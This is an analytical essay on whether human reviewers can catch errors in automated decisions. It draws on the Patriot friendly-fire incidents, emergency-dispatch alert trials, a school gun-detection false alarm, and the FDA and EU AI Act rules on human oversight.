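Two decades later, American crews accepted wrong classifications from the Patriot air-defence system. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to base when a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. To the crew, it looked like an attack on their own battery. The system had also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply.

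The crew had about a minute. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado by its flight path, using criteria that were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little training on false alarms.

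According to the board, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A longer review would have helped even if the crew had done nothing with the time. But they had no way of knowing that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Petrov, by contrast, didn't put himself in more immediate danger than anyone else by rejecting the warning.

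On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That way of operating would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

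When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very small error rate is enough to make many warnings wrong. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, or nearly a third of the total. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

An explanation could have shown the battery crew that fired on the Tornado that the classification rested on the flight path alone. That might have made them hesitate, but the aircraft's failure to reply to an identification request would have seemed to confirm the classification. They also needed evidence from outside the battery, such as the expected route of returning aircraft. Without it, a faithful explanation would have shown them more clearly how the system reached the wrong classification, but given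 them no firm reason to reject it.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Reviewers can also fail to act on software that is right, as happened with the Copenhagen tool for recognising cardiac arrests. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the tool on live calls.

The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second and raised an alert when the probability passed a threshold. In 16 months, it processed 169,049 calls and flagged a suspected arrest in 5,847. Blomberg and colleagues randomly assigned the eligible calls to two groups. In one, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen without reasons. In the other, the software recorded the alert but kept it hidden. Dispatchers had no countdown. If they accepted an alert, they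 were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The alert didn't make them faster either. They recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after a visible alert and about 22 seconds after a hidden one. In 22 calls, they missed the arrest even though the alert was on the screen.

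The trial had little chance of finding a large benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the alerts may have helped somewhat.

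Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt the alerts, since 82% of those they saw were false. If they had followed every alert in both groups, including those they weren't shown, they would have recognised another 54 arrests and sent another 1,519 ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how often those trips would delay help for someone else, which the trial didn't measure. The extra trips would have increased the total by only 2.7%, and dispatchers would have recognised many of the other arrests sooner.

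Hildt points out that no study has examined why the dispatchers didn't comply. Poor training, low trust, the false alerts and the lack of an explanation are all plausible reasons. An explanation could have been unusually useful here because the dispatcher could have checked it with the caller. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp in a way that sounds like snoring. If the screen had displayed *caller reports snoring; normal breathing not confirmed*, the dispatcher could have asked the caller to watch the patient's chest.

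But an explanation could have improved on 28 extra ambulances per arrest only by helping dispatchers identify the one alert in five or six that was right.

### A later trial in Sweden

Software had a more encouraging effect in a narrower task. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial included 1,245 situations in which two or more low-priority patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free.

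The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In half of the situations, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score. The mark was red if the software's confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher could click for more information about the assessment. Whether or not the software marked a patient, she discussed the patients with the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance.

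Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as right if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or if the patients were equally ill. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of situations with the software and 62.5% without it. The difference was only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.00 to 1.63. The researchers had planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis.

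The Swedish software may have had more influence because dispatchers asked for its advice when they had a choice to make, whereas the Copenhagen alerts interrupted calls and were usually wrong. Following mistaken advice from the Swedish software also didn't cause an extra trip, because the ambulance was going to one of the patients anyway. The trial can't show whether the additional information helped, because it was available to everyone who received the advice.

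There is still little evidence from real dispatch centres. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of those tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

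### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can also correctly reject a wrong decision and still fail to prevent the harm. On 20 October 2025, software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student as possibly holding a gun. He had been eating crisps after football practice. The software, made by Omnilert, searches images from thousands of school cameras for weapons.

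Omnilert's staff checked the image first and thought it showed a gun. The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that the staff forwarded the image to the school system with a short video and the camera's location. The school system's safety staff were then supposed to validate or cancel the alert, and only they were supposed to notify the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline.

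| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The system issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers approached with guns drawn. They detained four teenagers, searched at least one of them and found no weapon, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

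The three officials got the decision right in about two minutes. They probably didn't need an explanation of how the software worked, because they had pictures of the object and could check the decision directly. But Omnilert's staff had also looked at the image and reached the opposite judgement, so a picture doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch an error.

The failure came afterwards. According to The Banner, a local news organisation reporting on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone looking closely at the image on a phone could overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators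 that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police personnel, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

The principal needed to see the result of the review, such as *cancelled at 7:06 by school safety*, across the image she was enlarging. More explanation of the original alert wouldn't have solved this problem. A separate message works only if every recipient sees it before acting. Suppose each of 15 people has a 1% chance of missing a cancellation and calling the police. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them calls is about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵).

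The school system says it sends alerts to principals only to keep them informed. But nothing stopped a principal from starting a police response, so the official check could lead to a response but could not prevent one. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year. School officials said administrators had received training before the system went live, but they gave investigators no attendance logs to confirm it.

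The investigation also found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. A recipient who knew this would have had a strong reason to wait for the safety staff's decision. Investigators found no bias in the software and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The student's grandfather disagrees. He also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the finding about the software doesn't address.

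In November 2026, four students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert. No court has ruled on their claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating and that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert to the school's police officer. If the alert did carry that rating, it could have made the image more alarming without giving anyone a way to check the image.

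WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports a further allegation that the responding officers had the picture but didn't examine it before drawing their guns. The students also claim that the principal overrode the cancellation, but she told the inspector general that she hadn't seen it. A clearer display might have been enough if she missed it, but if she knowingly overrode it, the school system would also have needed a rule about who can reopen a cancelled alert. Omnilert said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" in its response to the lawsuit.

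### Chats that suggest a risk of suicide

AI companies also use people to check automated warnings about their users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a relative, friend or carer whom the company may alert. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

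A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they judge that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a brief message by email, by text or in the app. OpenAI says that a person reviews every notification before it goes out, and that it aims to finish each review in under an hour. The message needs a reviewer's approval, so it isn't sent automatically if no one objects in time.

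OpenAI doesn't specify whether reviewers see the whole conversation or an explanation of why the software flagged it. What they see could determine whether they catch a mistake. A reviewer who sees only a few flagged sentences might not realize that the user was writing a short story, which the full conversation may reveal. The reviewer could also miss a real emergency, because a sentence that looks harmless alone may be alarming after an hour of despairing messages.

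The contact receives almost no explanation. The message gives the general reason, encourages them to check in with the user and links to advice, but leaves out details of the chat to protect privacy. This seems reasonable because the contact, unlike the reviewer, can ring the user and ask. A mistaken message still does harm, because a parent who has read it can't simply forget it.

An hour is long compared with a dispatcher's 30 seconds, and someone in immediate danger could die while waiting. OpenAI reduces the risk from this delay by having ChatGPT continue to direct people to crisis lines and emergency services when appropriate, without needing approval. *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also states that the feature isn't an emergency service. The announcement doesn't report how many flags the reviewers reject or how many of their decisions are wrong, so it doesn't show how well the check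 works.

### Ninety seconds in the United Arab Emirates

Military threats leave much less time. In a panel discussion at Rabdan Academy in Abu Dhabi in May 2026, Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the national operations centre of the UAE's emergency management authority, said that response teams had often had just 90 seconds to act during missile and drone threats (Khaleej Times, *'People make the call'*, 2026). Staff monitored several systems at once to avoid missing a missile, and he emphasised that people made the decisions.

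Al Dhaheri said that a command room should filter risks, automate low-level responses and present decisions clearly, leaving people to judge the cases with serious consequences. Filtering matters because threats can arrive together. If ten appear at once and one officer has 90 seconds to decide about all of them, she has nine seconds for each. Al Dhaheri didn't describe what the software recommended in a particular attack or how often staff rejected its advice.

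Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE and a former deputy defence minister, told the same audience that the person who presses the button is responsible if the system recommends a wrong decision. He also warned that the screen can look fine when the measurements are wrong. An officer with nine seconds could do little about wrong measurements, but she would still be responsible.

The panel also heard about operators who delayed an interception because there were civilians below. Even if the incoming weapon's track was accurate and the recommendation to intercept was correct for air defence, the operators needed to know who was below to decide that they should wait.

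## What do regulators require?

In American medicine, whether a doctor has time to check a recommendation affects how the law treats the software that made it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps diagnose or treat patients. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies which products the FDA intends to oversee.

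### The independent-review test

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must use medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must give recommendations to a health professional without directing her judgement. It must be intended to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

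The FDA recommends meeting the fourth criterion by telling the professional which inputs the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. For example, the line *fainting: not asked* on the dispatcher's screen identifies missing data. A doctor could read about the software's development long before she meets the patient, but she has to read the patient's details at the time.

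The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet its criterion that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, because they are unlikely to have enough time to do so. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it remains a device, so its maker may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. In effect, the exemption lets a professional's review replace the agency's, but only if the professional has time to do it. The drug software in the review-time example would be a device even if its explanations were excellent, because the doctor has only about half a minute.

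Dispatch software may also fail to qualify for the exemption because of who uses it. The guidance defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. If a dispatcher has no such qualification, software that advises them isn't exempt, regardless of the deadline.

### Future heart attacks and the next 24 hours

One example in the FDA's guidance is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software. But if software with the same functions predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will oversee it as a device.

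The 24-hour example doesn't set a general cut-off. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online briefing in March, an official explains that the doctor in the example wouldn't have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction, but that other software warning of harm within 24 hours might pass the test. Use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device either.

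The 2022 version of the guidance also excluded time-critical software, but under the third criterion. The FDA moved this restriction to the fourth criterion in January 2026. The law firm Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software hasn't changed.

In 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options, even when only one made sense. It still considers that a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but it now won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Time-critical software doesn't qualify because it fails the fourth criterion, which is why the FDA treats the two heart-risk predictions differently.

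### Is the FDA's line in the right place?

Covington objects that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance's examples support this complaint. They include software that monitors whether someone is having a heart attack, but also software that uses measurements such as daily heart rate to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need to go to hospital. A doctor might have hours to review that prediction.

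Choosing a fixed number of hours wouldn't solve the problem, because what matters is whether the doctor has enough time for a proper review. She is more likely to have it with possible sepsis than with a cardiac arrest. The FDA could ask companies to estimate the time available and the time needed, and to explain how they measured each.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by another law firm, Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004, and that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. The first objection is fair. Later experiments would give the agency better support, but they don't show that time pressure always increases over-reliance.

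The FDA's main argument doesn't depend on that claim, though. A doctor can't review the software's recommendation if she has no time to read the basis for it, whether or not she is biased. Experience with urgent decisions may help her choose a treatment quickly, but it doesn't give her time to check that basis.

A more serious weakness is that the test depends on how the company intends people to use the software. A company can design and label a product for unhurried decisions, but a doctor in a crowded emergency department may still spend only ten seconds on each recommendation. The guidance says only that developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". At the March briefing, the FDA official said that the agency had no specific recommendations on the design of these tests, although it may ask a company for results.

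He also said that a product based on a large language model could meet the fourth criterion if it gave professionals enough information to review the basis for its recommendations. The guidance says professionals benefit from understanding how the software's logic was applied to the patient, so the FDA would have good reason to ask for evidence that the model's rationale is faithful.

### Emergency software under the EU AI Act

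The European Union's AI Act treats several emergency uses of AI as high-risk. The Act's *Annex III*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide which to send first, as well as systems for emergency patient triage. The Act regulates these systems but doesn't ban them, as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains.

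The main provision on human review is Article 14. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
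- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

This doesn't necessarily require a check before action. A dispatcher can "reverse" a ranking after it has taken effect, so a system that gives staff time to veto, or even one that acts first, might comply if its other safeguards matched the risk. A safe state is also hard to define for dispatch software. If someone stops it during a busy night, callers are safe only if staff can take over the ranking.

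Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border control if they consider the rule disproportionate. The Article has no such rule for ranking an emergency call or sending armed police to an address.

The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias also looks weak, because in the experiments AI errors still misled doctors who had been taught about AI. A warning in the provider's manual alone is unlikely to help reviewers catch more errors.

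### What emergency services must do

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions with a high-risk system and to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, the deployer, to interpret its output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

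For a dispatcher, authority means that she can reject a ranking without asking a supervisor, and support could include enough colleagues to keep the queue short. If the logs show when each ranking appeared and when she approved it, the service can check whether staff are approving rankings faster than anyone could read them.

A deployer must also inform people that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 26 doesn't specify when the deployer must do this, so it isn't clear whether an emergency service would have to tell callers during the call.

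The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation, but only after the decision has been made. A person can ask the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The man whose heart attack the software ranked as non-urgent could use this right to find out why no ambulance came. His request might help the service correct the software, but it would come too late to help the dispatcher who approved the ranking.

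### Later deadlines

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reports that the amendments delayed the duties for the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

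A system already in use when the duties take effect must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A public ambulance service that buys dispatch software in 2026 and does not change its design could therefore use it for almost four years before the duties apply.

The right to an explanation may already apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify them, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

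### Review time and proof that reviewers catch errors

| | FDA exemption | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each decision before it takes effect? | No, but a professional must be able to review the basis | Only for some biometric identification |
| Is there a minimum review time? | No, but time-critical software isn't exempt | No |
| Must anyone prove that reviewers catch errors? | No, though some developers may need usability tests | No catch rate or test specified |

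Regulators are right not to set a minimum review time, because the best length depends on how much harm a delay would cause. If the law required at least 30 seconds, the delay would kill some patients in cardiac arrest, yet 30 seconds would be too short for many other decisions.

The lack of a required test is harder to justify. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but a company could easily take that to mean a clear screen and a stop button. Testing dispatchers with deliberately wrong rankings would show whether they catch the errors.

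European authorities could still ask for such evidence without changing the Act. Providers must already prepare technical documents that demonstrate compliance, including with Article 14. The Commission is also supposed to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, which could state that providers must support any claim of effective oversight with test results.

### When required review is only symbolic

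Ben Green, a prominent critic of these requirements, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make faulty software look acceptable, because agencies and vendors can point to the person in charge and avoid responsibility. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

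This false security can do harm. Suppose an emergency service is choosing between two programs that rank calls by urgency. Of every 1,000 calls ranked as non-urgent, 50 are actually urgent with the better program and 100 with the cheaper one. The service buys the cheaper one because a dispatcher will review every ranking. If she catches 40% of the errors, 60 urgent callers still wait for a nurse, compared with 50 if the service had bought the better program and reviewed nothing.

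But if the same dispatcher reviewed the better program's rankings, only 30 urgent callers would wait. Her review is useful with either program if it doesn't cause too much delay or too many wrong rejections. The mistake was to accept worse software because she would review its rankings, without knowing her catch rate.

The AI Act partly guards against this mistake by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems in addition to its other requirements. The FDA guards against it by refusing to exempt software on the basis of human review when nobody has time to do that review.

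Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show that it is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they plan to use. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. This would be demanding for a small ambulance service, but several services using the same software could share the cost of testing.

There are also reasons to keep the legal requirement even where reviewers catch few individual errors. Without it, a service could remove the override button to save time, or discipline a dispatcher for using it. Staff with the authority to stop a system can also respond to failures its developers never tested for, such as a faulty update.
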